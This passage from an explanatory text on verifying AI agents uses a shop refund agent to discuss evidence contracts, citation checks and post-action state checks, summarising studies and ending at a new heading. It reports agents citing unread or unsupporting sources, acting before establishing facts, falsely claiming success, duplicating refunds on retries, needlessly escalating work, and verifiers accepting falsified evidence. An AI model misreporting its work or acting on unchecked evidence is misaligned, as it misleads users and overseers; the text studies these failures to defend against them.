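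Learning from traces also misses preconditions that the tool doesn't enforce. For example, if a refund tool accepts any refund up to the order total, its traces will never show that the shop forbids refunds after the return window. That precondition exists only in the shop's policy, so a person has to add it to the contract.

### Requirements that are missing or excessive

An agent can satisfy every clause of a contract and still do the wrong thing if the contract omits a necessary requirement. In Meyer's notation, a missing postcondition is equivalent to `ensure True`, which any final state satisfies. The refund contract above has such a gap. Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund only after the item has come back. R02 requires the agent to read the policy, but no clause requires a warehouse record of the return. An agent could accept the customer's claim that the item was returned, issue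 the refund, and pass R06.

Song accepts that a contract can test only what it specifies. To find the gaps, Song compares every run in daily use with the contract and its library of scenarios, and groups the runs that match none of them for experts to examine. This is likely to reveal an unfamiliar kind of request sooner than a missing requirement for a warehouse record, because a premature refund looks like an ordinary one. The shop would probably discover that omission through a stock count or a complaint, and then add the clause. The objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof that the agent did the right thing, but a weaker reason to have no contract. Without one, the requirement would still be missing, and nobody would have a list on which to notice that.

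A contract can also require so much evidence that agents stop when they could have finished. Song calls it avoidable abstention when an agent refuses or escalates despite having the evidence and authority to proceed, and counts it as a separate failure. Limiting the rate of these failures keeps an agent from passing its safety tests by sending everything to staff.

Song's invented example of an agent that approves product reviews shows why that limit can't be the only goal. The agent needlessly escalates 10 of 20 test cases. After a change to its prompt, it needlessly escalates only 3, but it publishes personal data in 3 of another 20 cases. Song blocks the release despite its better overall score. After a further revision, the agent needlessly escalates 2 cases and publishes no personal data.

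However, an agent can score well on this measure even when the contract itself is faulty. Song classes an abstention as appropriate when required evidence is missing, even if the requirement was unreasonable. Suppose the shop's contract required the card issuer's entry before the agent could report any refund. The shop normally can't see that entry, so the agent would abstain every time, and each abstention would count as correct. Song's inspection of data sources before release should expose the problem, because the team would have to mark the entry as unavailable. A shop that skipped the inspection could still notice that its agent never finished a refund without help.

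Meyer recommends renegotiating a contract that demands too much. The shop could stop requiring the issuer's entry and have the agent tell customers that the payment company has processed the refund, without promising that the money is back on the card.

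## Linking stated facts to their sources

The shop's contract specifies which records an agent must read before it refunds order 4471, but the agent's conclusion still has to follow from those records. The claim "Order 4471 is eligible for a refund" depends on two sources, the order record and a version of the refund policy, and the agent can make a mistake with either.

Suppose the customer bought the item on 28 August and asks for a refund on 18 September, 21 days later. The shop used to accept returns for 30 days, but it shortened the period to 14 days for orders placed from 1 September. The 30-day policy still applies to this order, so an agent that relies on today's policy page would wrongly refuse the refund. R02 in the contract requires the "current" policy, so the shop should change this to the version that applies to the order.

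### Four questions about a source

| Question | Order record | Refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | The order database contains an order 4471 | The shop published the version that the agent cites |
| Did the agent read it in this run? | The trace contains a look-up that returned this order | The trace contains the text of that version |
| Does it concern the right entity and date? | The order belongs to this customer, and the record is up to date | The version covers orders placed on 28 August |
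| Does it support the statement? | The record gives 28 August as the purchase date | The policy allows 30 days, and no exclusion covers the item |

A source has to pass all four checks. A program can usually compare identifiers and dates to decide whether a source exists, whether the agent retrieved it and which order it concerns. Deciding whether it supports the statement can require interpreting the wording, for example if the policy excludes "personalised goods" and the customer bought an engraved watch. A derived value, such as the 21 days since purchase, also needs recomputing from its inputs.

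### Whether the source exists and the agent read it

Commercial language models and research agents fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). A link that fails to load doesn't prove fabrication, since the page may have moved or may block automated visitors. An order number is easier to check, because a shop can look in its own database to see whether the order exists.

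An agent can also cite a real source that it never opened. It might assume from its training that shops usually allow 30 days, and then attach the address of this shop's policy. *Wayfinder* (2026), a system that learns from agents' citations where to search, guards against this with a simple rule:

verified citations = {d : id(d) ∈ I and d ∈ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …}

Here, I is the set of document identifiers the agent cited, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the sets of documents its tool calls returned. The system discards any cited identifier that doesn't match a returned document.

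The rule would still accept a policy that appeared in search results but that the agent never opened. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a paper on biomedical research agents, therefore keeps separate records of the documents an agent retrieved, those it read and the sentences it cited. For order 4471, a search might return the titles of three policy versions. Only a further call that returned the text of the August version would show that the agent had received the relevant clause. Even then, the trace wouldn't show that the model relied on it.

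Agents also cite sources that they know only through somebody else's summary. The shop's agent might read "30-day returns" in an internal note and cite the policy itself. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes a small review in which 20 of 33 bracketed citations were relayed in this way. The reviewer compared 28 of the 33 with excerpts from the sources they credited, and found full support for 8, partial support for 8 and none for 12. Even among the 12 direct citations, 5 had no support in the excerpt.

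The same review shows how a crude check can reward the wrong behaviour. One response, in Spanish, openly credited the summary before naming the sources behind it. The automated audit recognised only citations in brackets, so it recorded none for this response, but it credited the bracketed citations in answers that hid their use of the summary.

Software has to record the links between facts and their sources while the agent works, because they can be impossible to reconstruct later. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes an attempt to trace evidence from search results into drafts and final reports. Every search result had a web address, but only 6 of 11,241 passages in the agents' first drafts contained one. The researchers concluded that they couldn't determine from the data how the agents had used their evidence.

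### The right order and the right charge

An agent can take a number from a real source it has read and still attribute it to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines such errors in papers written by AI research agents, where a reported value has to match an entry in the experiment's records. In these papers, identifying which entry a claim refers to is harder than judging whether the entry supports it.

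Confusing two entries does more harm when the agent acts on the result. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer with two card charges, C1 and C2. To refund C2, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and matches the requested amount. If the agent looks up C1 and finds $49.99, it has learned nothing about C2, even if C2 is also for $49.99. The refund may still go through for the correct amount, and the final state of the database would look correct even though the agent was right only by luck.

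Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 656 simulated cases to detect this. Its Evidence Ledger records each fact that the agent establishes, where the fact came from and which entity it describes. Let R(a) be the set of facts that an action a requires. The action is supported only if

for every r in R(a), the agent established r before a

Unlike a gate on completion, this condition applies before the agent changes anything, so it could stop an unsupported refund.

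The researchers tested five models, each with two harnesses. In cases that called for no action, the agents were still supposed to investigate, but they stopped before completing the investigation in 21.7–62.9% of runs, depending on the model and harness. In cases that called for a single action, 37.0–66.9% of the runs in which the agent tried to act had it doing so before it had all the required evidence. When agents waited for the evidence, they succeeded 93–100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, and 83% of the time in the other.

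Most of these agents could therefore carry out an action correctly once they had established the facts. They could also judge whether an action was justified when they were given the facts. On one set of single-action cases, three combinations judged a proposed action correctly at least 95% of the time, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three agents still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though sometimes perhaps only after acting. A trace that contains the right look-up is therefore weak evidence by itself that the agent had the record, so the check has to examine what the look-up returned.

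The agents acted less often when the requester claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. They acted in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases with this claim, compared with 20 to 23 without it. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the experiment doesn't establish why it had this effect.

The benchmark hid its evidence requirements from the agents, so its failure rates apply to agents that had to work out what to establish. An agent that could read the shop's contract might do better. Either way, the shop can use software to compare the charge identifier in a refund request with those in the agent's earlier look-ups and block the request if none match.

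Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, apply a similar control to statements of fact. Their agent briefs investors on Korean companies from a register of 113 approved statements, drawn from financial filings and other public sources. Each statement has a company identifier, and ordinary code selects which statements the language model may use. This keeps a figure for Samsung Electronics out of an answer about Samsung SDI, though both belong to the same corporate group.

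### Partial and changing records

The right record can also be incomplete, or can change after the agent reads it. The evidence contract in *No Trace, No Claim* deals with this by attaching a description to every result that an agent obtains from a database. The description has five parts:

- **Result identity** fixes exactly which result the agent received, using a hash of its contents.
- **Belief state** is what the database held when the agent queried it.
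- **Completeness** records how many rows matched and whether the agent received all of them.
- **Approximation** shows whether the result is exact or an estimate, for example one based on a sample.
- **Provenance** identifies the operation that produced the result.

The belief state matters because people correct databases. Suppose the order record gives 28 August as the purchase date when the agent approves the refund, and a week later an employee corrects it to 12 August. The customer had asked for the refund 37 days after the corrected date, so the order was never eligible. If the correction overwrote the old date, an auditor would think the agent had ignored the policy. Keeping both versions would let the auditor see that the agent had applied the policy correctly to a wrong date.

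A failure during development led to the completeness field. A model queried a database to find how many accounts could be reached from a given account in a network, and the database returned only the first 100 of 343 rows. The reply included the total and a flag marking the result as truncated, but the model used neither. It counted the 100 rows and reported "100 reachable accounts". A check that compared the answer only with the returned rows would have passed it, because there were 100 of them.

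The system therefore marks a truncated result as incomplete and carries the mark forward to everything calculated from it. It can't certify a marked count as a count of the full result. In 15 test cases built around mistaking a partial count for a full one, the system caught every error with the mark and none without it. The error was rarer in ordinary development tasks, where the mark changed only three verdicts.

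A partial result can prove some claims but not others. Under the shop's limit of three refunds a year, if the first page of results shows four, the agent can state that the customer is over the limit without checking later pages. To state that a customer is within the limit, the agent needs every page. Eligibility rules often require the agent to show that something is absent, as in this second case.

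*No Trace, No Claim* also measures the effect of withholding unsupported claims. Without withholding, 21 of 220 answers contained at least one claim that failed verification. With it, the system gave 199 answers, and none contained such a claim. This result was guaranteed because the same verifier was used to remove claims and to count failures. Tests with planted errors are better evidence. The verifier caught all 500 false counts and identifiers and all 60 values taken from the wrong belief state, and it flagged none of 87 correct answers.

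However, the verifier caught none of 100 answers that left out valid members of a set. It confirmed that every item in the answer was in the evidence, but didn't check whether the answer had left any out. If the shop's agent listed two earlier refunds and omitted a third, both listed refunds would pass. To catch the omission, the shop would have to check that the agent's list contains the same refunds as the payment service's complete list.

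Even a fully supported answer can be wrong. Only about 55% of the 199 answers were correct, because an agent can choose the wrong operation and report its result accurately. For example, an agent asked whether order 4471 is eligible might report, with a correct citation, that the customer has had no refunds this year, which wouldn't answer the question.

### Citations that resolve but don't support the claim

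A citation resolves when somebody can follow it to an existing source. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found that a contract can make this much more likely. They had an AI auditor look for failures in 100 traces of simulated office work. The auditor had to cite the steps that showed each failure it reported. In this study, a citation resolved if it named an existing step, correctly identified the interaction involved and quoted the text word for word.

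When a reporting contract required citations in this form, all the citations resolved in 80 of the auditor's 81 findings. With a short free-text prompt instead, the same model produced 87 findings, and all the citations resolved in only 42 of them. Both versions flagged all 44 traces in which a planned failure had occurred. On those traces, the contract made the auditor's findings much easier to check but didn't help the auditor detect more of the failures.

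Ma and colleagues credit the contract rather than the model, partly because two other models scored above 95% with it. But the free-text version lacked the contract's inspection tools and the validator that checked reports before submission, as well as its instructions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The model mattered too. Grok 4.20 Reasoning managed 21 of 28 findings with the full contract and reported nothing on the other 72 traces. It often declared a trace free of problems before receiving the output of its own inspection commands, yet 97 of its 100 reports followed the required format.

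Ma and colleagues assess separately whether the cited steps prove the finding. One of their traces shows why this is necessary. An employee asked an assistant about a colleague's possible move to another team. The assistant consulted an HR agent and received only a fragment of data containing an employee identifier. It then told the employee that HR had confirmed the move. A citation to the HR agent's reply would resolve, since the reply exists, but the reply did not confirm the move.

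*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence, expresses the distinction formally. For a document d and a claim c:

citation error = CITED(d, c) ∧ ¬SUPPORTED(d, c)

attribution gap = SUPPORTED(d, c) ∧ ¬CITED(d, c)

CITED means the agent asserts that the document backs the claim, while SUPPORTED means a separate check found that it does. An agent that cites the 14-day policy for order 4471's eligibility makes a citation error. If it reads the 30-day policy, reaches the right answer and cites nothing, it leaves an attribution gap.

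The link checks in Ahn and Kim's investment agent test only whether citations resolve. Each cited source must lead to a registered set of links, a public address or a documented fallback. All 109 expected references resolved in the answers to 30 fixed test questions, but a template rather than a language model wrote those answers. The checks also caught all seven faults that Ahn and Kim planted, including a broken source link.

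When language models wrote the answers, the source links passed in all 270 runs, but only 252 answers included references to the approved statements the software had selected. Readers of the other 18 could open the sources but couldn't tell which approved statements the answer was based on. Ahn and Kim didn't test whether the approved statements were correct. If someone had registered the wrong revenue figure, references to it would still have resolved.

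Research agents on the open web often cite working links that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports in answer to research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

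Models cited sources less reliably when they were allowed to do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources, but didn't test this directly.

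These figures may overstate the problem. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the model may not have meant to cite. A language model judged the support, and it failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't address it or was unclear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that evaluations with an earlier method, FACT, gave citation accuracies of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The models that Onweller and colleagues tested are also older than those in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Still, the gap between working links and supported claims is too large for the shop to treat a working link as proof.

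A refund agent reads a few records rather than 150 web pages, so it has fewer chances to mix them up. It can still lose the connection between a fact and its source if several agents share the work. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such losses in three research systems by comparing each agent's output with the material it had received. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of these errors were statements that the orchestrator's material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations and reliance on uncited material. These percentages are approximate, because the language model that classified the errors agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of a 50-sentence sample.

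Agents that condensed one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than most other agents. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of another agent's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%. Similarly, if one agent looks up the shop's policy for order 4471 and another decides on the refund, the first should pass on the wording of the 30-day clause, with its version and dates, rather than a note that the order "looks eligible".

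## Showing that an action had its claimed effect

Once the agent has established that order 4471 is eligible, it can send the refund request. The shop must then check whether the refund happened. R06 in the contract contains the basic procedure, which works for most actions. Software records the relevant state, the agent acts, and a separate program reads the state again and compares it with the result the contract requires.

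Mansoor and colleagues explain the need for the second reading by separating two channels, either of which can fail without the other. An action changes the world through the effect channel, and the agent learns of the change through the response channel.

### Requests, replies and effects

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent produces a well-formed operation, the tool sends it, the database returns success, and the workflow starts the next job. Every component has worked, but these signals don't show which lasting changes the operation made. They could have been the same if the operation had also marked a second invoice as paid.

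A program can report success without doing what the user requested. Programs run from a command line return a number when they finish, and 0 conventionally means success. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commands that ask a question before acting. When nobody could answer because the software had closed the program's input, 18 of 156 commands returned 0 without doing what the user had requested. For example, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data, removed nothing. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally ask for, including one that created a security key with an empty passphrase.

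Yang and colleagues then kept the input open and told the agent when a program was waiting for an answer. False claims of success fell from 34 to 9 across five models. The agents reported more accurately because they could see more of what the program was doing.

The opposite mistake is to treat a request as an effect. In one of Gao's simulated tasks, an agent working for a user named alice tried to resolve a support ticket in the name of "audit". The system refused, and the attempt left its state unchanged. The agent then resolved the ticket in alice's name and passed. A checker that read only the requests might have reported a violation that never took effect. If the payment service refuses the refund agent's mistaken request for $2,450 and then pays its corrected request for $245, the customer has received one correct refund.

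### A checker that doesn't rely on the agent

The program that reads the state should not rely on the agent's conclusions. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, starts a new checker when the agent declares that it has finished. The checker receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It can't edit the work it inspects. It also has to find the file or database named in the task, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If the check fails, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct the problem.

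For order 4471, such a checker would look up the refund at the payment service and ignore a file called `refund_confirmed.txt` in the agent's own folder.

Checking the actual state after an action improves some models' final reports more than others. In an experiment in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), some tools completed only part of an action but reported full completion. Checking the actual state made the final report correct in a net 14 of 27 paired runs. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at 26 to 78 percentage points. A GPT model gained nothing because its cautious reports already avoided false claims of completion.

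### Late, partial and reversed refunds

Mansoor and colleagues have their checker return true, false or unknown. The third result is necessary because a refund may not be visible yet, or may not be visible to the shop at all:

| What has happened | What the checker finds | Result | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund exists, but the database copy is out of date | No refund | Unknown | Wait and read again |
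| The payment service is still processing the refund | Status "pending" | Unknown | Wait, and tell the customer only that it has sent the request |
| The agent refunded $45 instead of $245 | A refund for 4500 | False | Refund the remaining 20000, not 24500 |
| The refund succeeded, but the bank later returned the money | "Succeeded", then "failed" | True, then false | Reopen the case and read the reason |
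| The payment service has finished, but the card issuer's records are closed to the shop | Nothing about the customer's account | Unknown | Claim only that the payment service has processed the refund |

A pending refund doesn't meet the condition in R06, so a simple program might label it false. That label would be dangerous if it led the agent to try again. Repeating the request isn't enough for the partial refund either, because the customer has already received the first $45.

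Mansoor and colleagues measured the effect of checking whether an action had worked before retrying it. In a simulator, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model activated customer accounts and recorded invoices while the tools timed out, showed old data or completed only part of a job. One version of the agent repeated a failed call immediately. The other first read the state and repeated the call only if the intended change was absent. It also sent an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice.

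With the most frequent faults, retrying immediately duplicated an effect in 72% of the account runs and 76% of the invoice runs. Checking before retrying reduced both figures to 20%. Each combination of task, fault level and method had only 25 runs, and the reduction was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. Even with the most frequent faults, the invoice agent that retried immediately reached the required final state in 96% of runs, so anyone looking only at the success score would miss most of its duplicates. R06 guards against this by requiring one new refund.

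In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one that checked before retrying and 58% for one that retried immediately. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. However, the simulator had only two tasks, and its designers wrote the checks by hand.

The shop would have to adapt this procedure in two ways. The published version returns "failure" when it runs out of attempts, even if the last check was inconclusive. A colleague who saw "failure" might issue a second refund, so the shop should report "unknown" instead. The published version also builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period, so two legitimate $50 refunds on the same order could receive the same key, and the payment service would ignore the second. Adding a separate number for each intended refund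 would avoid this.

An old request can also take effect after a check has passed. Suppose the agent requests a $50 partial refund and the request is delayed in a queue. The agent finds no refund and sends another request, which succeeds. The checker then finds exactly one $50 refund, but a minute later the first request leaves the queue and the customer gets a second $50. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) looks for such errors by checking the state when the tool acknowledges completion and again after each remaining step of an older attempt. The shop can't watch those steps inside a payment company, but it can give both requests the same key and check the refund list again later.

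A refund may still fail or be reversed after the checker has correctly confirmed it. If the money comes back, Stripe records the reason and the identifier of the transaction that returned it to the shop's balance. The reason affects what the shop should do next. For example, if the customer disputed the original charge while the refund was pending, Stripe recommends handling the dispute instead of refunding, because doing both could pay the customer twice. Adyen's *refund webhooks* describes a `REFUNDED_REVERSED` message for reversed refunds, in addition to the failure message. The shop should therefore store the time of each successful check and reopen the case if either message arrives.

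### EvidenceNet's required observations

An agent can confirm a refund by checking one obvious place, but other actions affect several systems, and no single agent can inspect them all. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) study this problem in computer networks in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* Their system, EvidenceNet, coordinates agents that each configure and observe only their own part of a network. This division limits the damage from a mistake, but an agent that has set up one router correctly can't see whether a router outside its part has learned the new route.

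EvidenceNet breaks the required evidence into observation atoms, the smallest observations needed to check a property of the network. Each atom specifies four things, shown here as they might apply to the refund:

- **a source**, such as the payment service
- **an exact query**, such as a request for every refund on the payment for order 4471
- **a parser with a success condition**, which extracts the relevant values from the reply and tests them, for example for one new refund of 24500 in US dollars with the status "succeeded"
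- **a freshness rule**, such as a requirement that nobody has changed the payment since the query

The completion contract lists every property and its atoms. One property may need several atoms. For example, two routers have a working connection only if each reports the other as its neighbour, so the contract requires an observation from both.

After the agents have made their changes, trusted software runs the queries. A component called the evidence broker stores each reply in a record with its source, command, complete output, time and a hash, which is a short value calculated from the output that would change if somebody altered the output. The record also has an epoch number. The epoch rises after every successful configuration command sent through EvidenceNet, which makes all earlier observations stale. Agents can't create or edit these records.

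The records for one decision make up a dossier, D. If O is the set of required atoms and eₒ is the record for atom o, EvidenceNet accepts the work as complete when A(D) is true:

A(D) = C(D, O) ∧ X(D, O) ∧ V(D) ∧ [for every o in O: B(eₒ, o) ∧ F(eₒ) ∧ Q(eₒ, o) ∧ S(D, o)]

| Term | What must be true | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| C, coverage | Every atom has a usable record, and the verifier has given a decision on each atom exactly once | The refund list and the order record are both present |
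| X, cross-checks | Records agree wherever the contract requires it | The order database and the payment service give the same payment identifier |
| V, overall verdict | The verifier recommends accepting the work | A model recommends accepting the refund as complete |
| B, binding | The record matches its request, source, command, atom and hash | The list came from the payment service and concerns this payment |
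| F, freshness | The record is still current | Nobody has changed the payment since the query |
| Q, task condition | The parsed reply meets the atom's success condition | There is one new refund for 24500 with the right status |
| S, support | The verifier judges that the evidence supports the atom | A model finds that the list supports the claim of a refund |

The verifier is a language model, while ordinary code decides C, X, B, F and Q. Because every term must be true, the model can block completion but can't overrule a failed check. EvidenceNet applies the formula after collecting the evidence and again immediately before submitting the result.

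### The EvidenceNet experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on small virtual networks running real routing software. In the first experiment, they recorded 45 runs in which agents made one of three kinds of network change. Each trace contained the agent's commands and the immediate replies, but no later observations. They replayed the commands in fresh copies of the network, and a separate evaluator checked whether the result met the task's requirements. It did in 32 runs and did not in the other 13.

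A method that used only the action records rejected all 45 cases, including 32 successes and 13 failures, because the records couldn't establish the final state. EvidenceNet collected new observations after the changes, and it accepted all 32 successes and rejected all 13 failures.

The comparison method had no observations of the final network, so it could hardly have accepted anything on good grounds. The perfect score therefore shows the value of collecting those observations, but not that EvidenceNet uses them better than another well-designed checker would. The experiment also shows that refusing to accept unchecked work, with no way to check it, would have stopped every successful change.

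The second experiment kept the observations but gave some of them the wrong origin or age. The researchers took one successful trace from each of the three tasks and replayed it three times under five conditions, for nine cases per condition:

| Condition | Was the network correct? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by the deterministic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid evidence | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
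| Evidence from the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Substituted record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Old evidence kept after a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| New evidence collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only method accepted all 27 cases with wrong-source, substituted or stale evidence because the text in each record looked satisfactory, while the deterministic checks rejected them all. The network was correct in 18 of these cases, so a rejection could mean that the evidence was invalid, not that the action had failed. A shop in the same position should collect the evidence again before considering another refund.

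Adding the language-model verifier to the deterministic checks changed none of these decisions. A third experiment tested whether the verifier could find problems that the checks didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues made four altered versions of each of six valid dossiers, for a total of 24. One version used an outdated snapshot, and another attributed the output to a command outside the contract. The third included an observation that a later one contradicted, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device.

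Two verifiers, using GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all six valid dossiers and all 24 altered ones. They gave the same answers in each of three attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped. A small rule-based program accepted the six valid dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones, but its designers had written it for the four defects in the altered dossiers, and it might not detect a fifth. The two models are a narrow sample, and stronger ones might do better. For known defects, writing a rule is the safer choice.

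EvidenceNet could also attempt one repair after a failed check. In nine runs with faults in a single router, one repair round fixed every fault, while all nine runs without repair failed. But every repair sent commands to all three routers, although only one was known to need repair. A refund agent that did the same might change two neighbouring orders while correcting order 4471, so the shop would need to limit which orders a repair can change.

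All these results depend on trusting the software that coordinates the agents, runs the queries, stores the records and makes the decision. EvidenceNet also relies on routers to report their state accurately, and it doesn't detect changes that bypass its interfaces. It reads routers one after another, so the records don't describe the whole network at a single moment. A digital signature could prove who issued a record, but not that the record is accurate. The evaluation covered six tasks, small networks and one version of the routing software.

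For the shop, the most serious of these limits is that changes can happen outside its software. A colleague can issue a refund from the payment company's website, or a bank can return the money, without advancing any of the shop's counters. The shop therefore needs a time limit like the one in R04 and messages from the payment service, as well as a record of its own changes.

### Checking the whole goal

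A task with several steps can also fail as a whole even when every step passes. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in software that controls robots. A robot's controller may report "done" when it has accepted a command or when the robot has stopped moving, but neither proves that the robot has completed its task.

After each step, RegenHarness assembles a packet with references to observations from before and after the action, estimates of the robot's position, and the facts that the controller proposes to record. The packet also identifies the task, the step and the version of the state from which the robot started. A separate verifier then tests the conditions for that step. It may use the controller's "done" signal, but that signal is never enough on its own. The verifier doesn't receive the planner's conclusion that the step succeeded.

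If the conditions hold, a final gate checks that the evidence belongs to this attempt and this version of the task, so evidence that the robot reached yesterday's destination doesn't count toward today's journey. Once every required step has passed, another verifier checks the conditions in the user's original request. The robot can report success only after this check passes.

In a demonstration, a user asked a four-legged robot to check an office storage area. The robot had to travel there, take eight photographs, have a model analyse them, send a message to a group, return and speak its report. Arriving at the storage area would have completed only the first step. The records of the message and the speech came from the sending systems, so they showed that delivery and playback had finished, but not that anybody had read the message or heard the report.

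A second demonstration shows why observations from before an action can matter. The robot had to travel around an 18.83-metre circuit and finish where it began. It started about 0.23 metres from the goal, already within the permitted 0.40 metres, so a check of its final position would have passed even if it had never moved. The software therefore required evidence that the robot had left, followed the route and returned. For the same reason, R06 requires a new refund for order 4471.

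The final check of the goal would also help the shop. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on order 4471 but wants to keep a loyalty discount on the account. The refund succeeds and the agent sends a correct message, so both steps pass their checks. If the shop's software automatically removed the discount when it recorded the refund, only a check against the original request would reveal the mistake.

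Wang, Jie and colleagues have not yet shown how many such errors RegenHarness prevents. They describe how they would compare it with simpler systems under faults such as missing evidence and false "done" signals, but report no results. Their demonstrations show that the procedure can work on a real robot, but not how reliably it works.

### Screenshots as evidence

Some agents work through a web page or an ordinary program and have no direct access to its database. If the refund agent used the payment company's website, its screenshots might be the only detailed evidence of what happened. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed a system called the Universal Verifier to judge such evidence. It compares the agent's claims with the images using five categories:

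| Category | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Failure | The page shows a booking calendar, but the agent says there is no booking system |
| Fabrication | Failure | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot |
| Omission | Failure | The agent names the best team in a hockey conference after viewing only one of its two divisions |
| Supported inference from absence | Success | No page the agent visited offers online booking, and the agent reports this |
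| Visual confirmation without an explicit statement | Success | The images confirm a detail that the agent's answer doesn't mention |

The difference between an omission and a supported inference depends partly on general knowledge. A verifier may be able to use general knowledge to determine that a hockey conference has two divisions, but not how many pages of refunds a particular customer has. R02's rule about reaching the last page therefore has to apply to screenshots too.

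The Universal Verifier first writes criteria from the task alone, which keeps it from fitting them to the agent's behaviour. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. It scores the criteria once using only the agent's actions and text, and again using the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim. In one case, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%. The verifier also looks for side effects that the user didn't request, such as an extra product in a shopping basket.

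It gives separate scores for process and outcome. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only criteria that apply. The outcome score is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If the refund page is out of service and the agent reports this clearly, it can receive full marks for process but fail on outcome, because the customer has no refund. The process score helps developers distinguish this kind of failure from one caused by a careless agent. The shop should use only the outcome score to decide what to tell the customer.

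Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human judgements of 246 runs by one agent, Fara-7B. Their own annotators judged 140 runs, and outside annotators judged the other 106. In the table, a false positive is a run that the verifier passed and people failed, and a false negative is the reverse. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

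| Score | Runs | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 140 | 81% | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Outcome | 106 | 88% | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |
| Process | 140 | 81% | 4% | 24% | 0.59 |
| Process | 106 | 78% | 20% | 29% | 0.43 |

Two older verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, passed between 22% and 60% of the runs whose outcomes people judged to be failures. When they used GPT-5.2, the same model as the Universal Verifier, they passed only 10% and 7% of the failed runs in the first set, but rejected 44% and 57% of the successful ones. The Universal Verifier's design was better overall, although much of the reduction in false positives came from the stronger model.

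The paper concludes that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The results for the 106 outside runs support this less firmly than the table suggests, because the annotators gave those runs the labels used in the table after seeing the verifier's decision and reasons. For the labels they gave beforehand, kappa between the verifier and the annotators on the outcome was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs the annotators considered successful.

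After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 34 individual outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly justified. One annotator had accepted an agent's claims about the services at several parcel shops because they sounded normal, then found that no screenshot showed those services. The verifier probably detected errors that the annotators had missed, but seeing its answer may also have influenced them.

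If the shop used this verifier for refunds and its error rates stayed the same, few failed refunds would pass, but staff would have to review almost a third of the successful ones. The verifier would also be expensive to run. One typical run with 47 screenshots required 65 calls to language models, whereas reading a refund record takes a single request to the payment service. The record is also better evidence. A screenshot of a "Refund successful" banner proves only that the page displayed those words, and a website may display them as soon as it accepts the request.

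## Turning required evidence into test cases

The shop's contract allows the agent to write "processed" only after a separate program has read the refund record. Before relying on that rule, the shop needs to know what its agent and checking software do when the record is missing, out of date or for another order. These conditions may be rare in daily use, so the shop has to create them in tests.

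### From a rule to a concrete case

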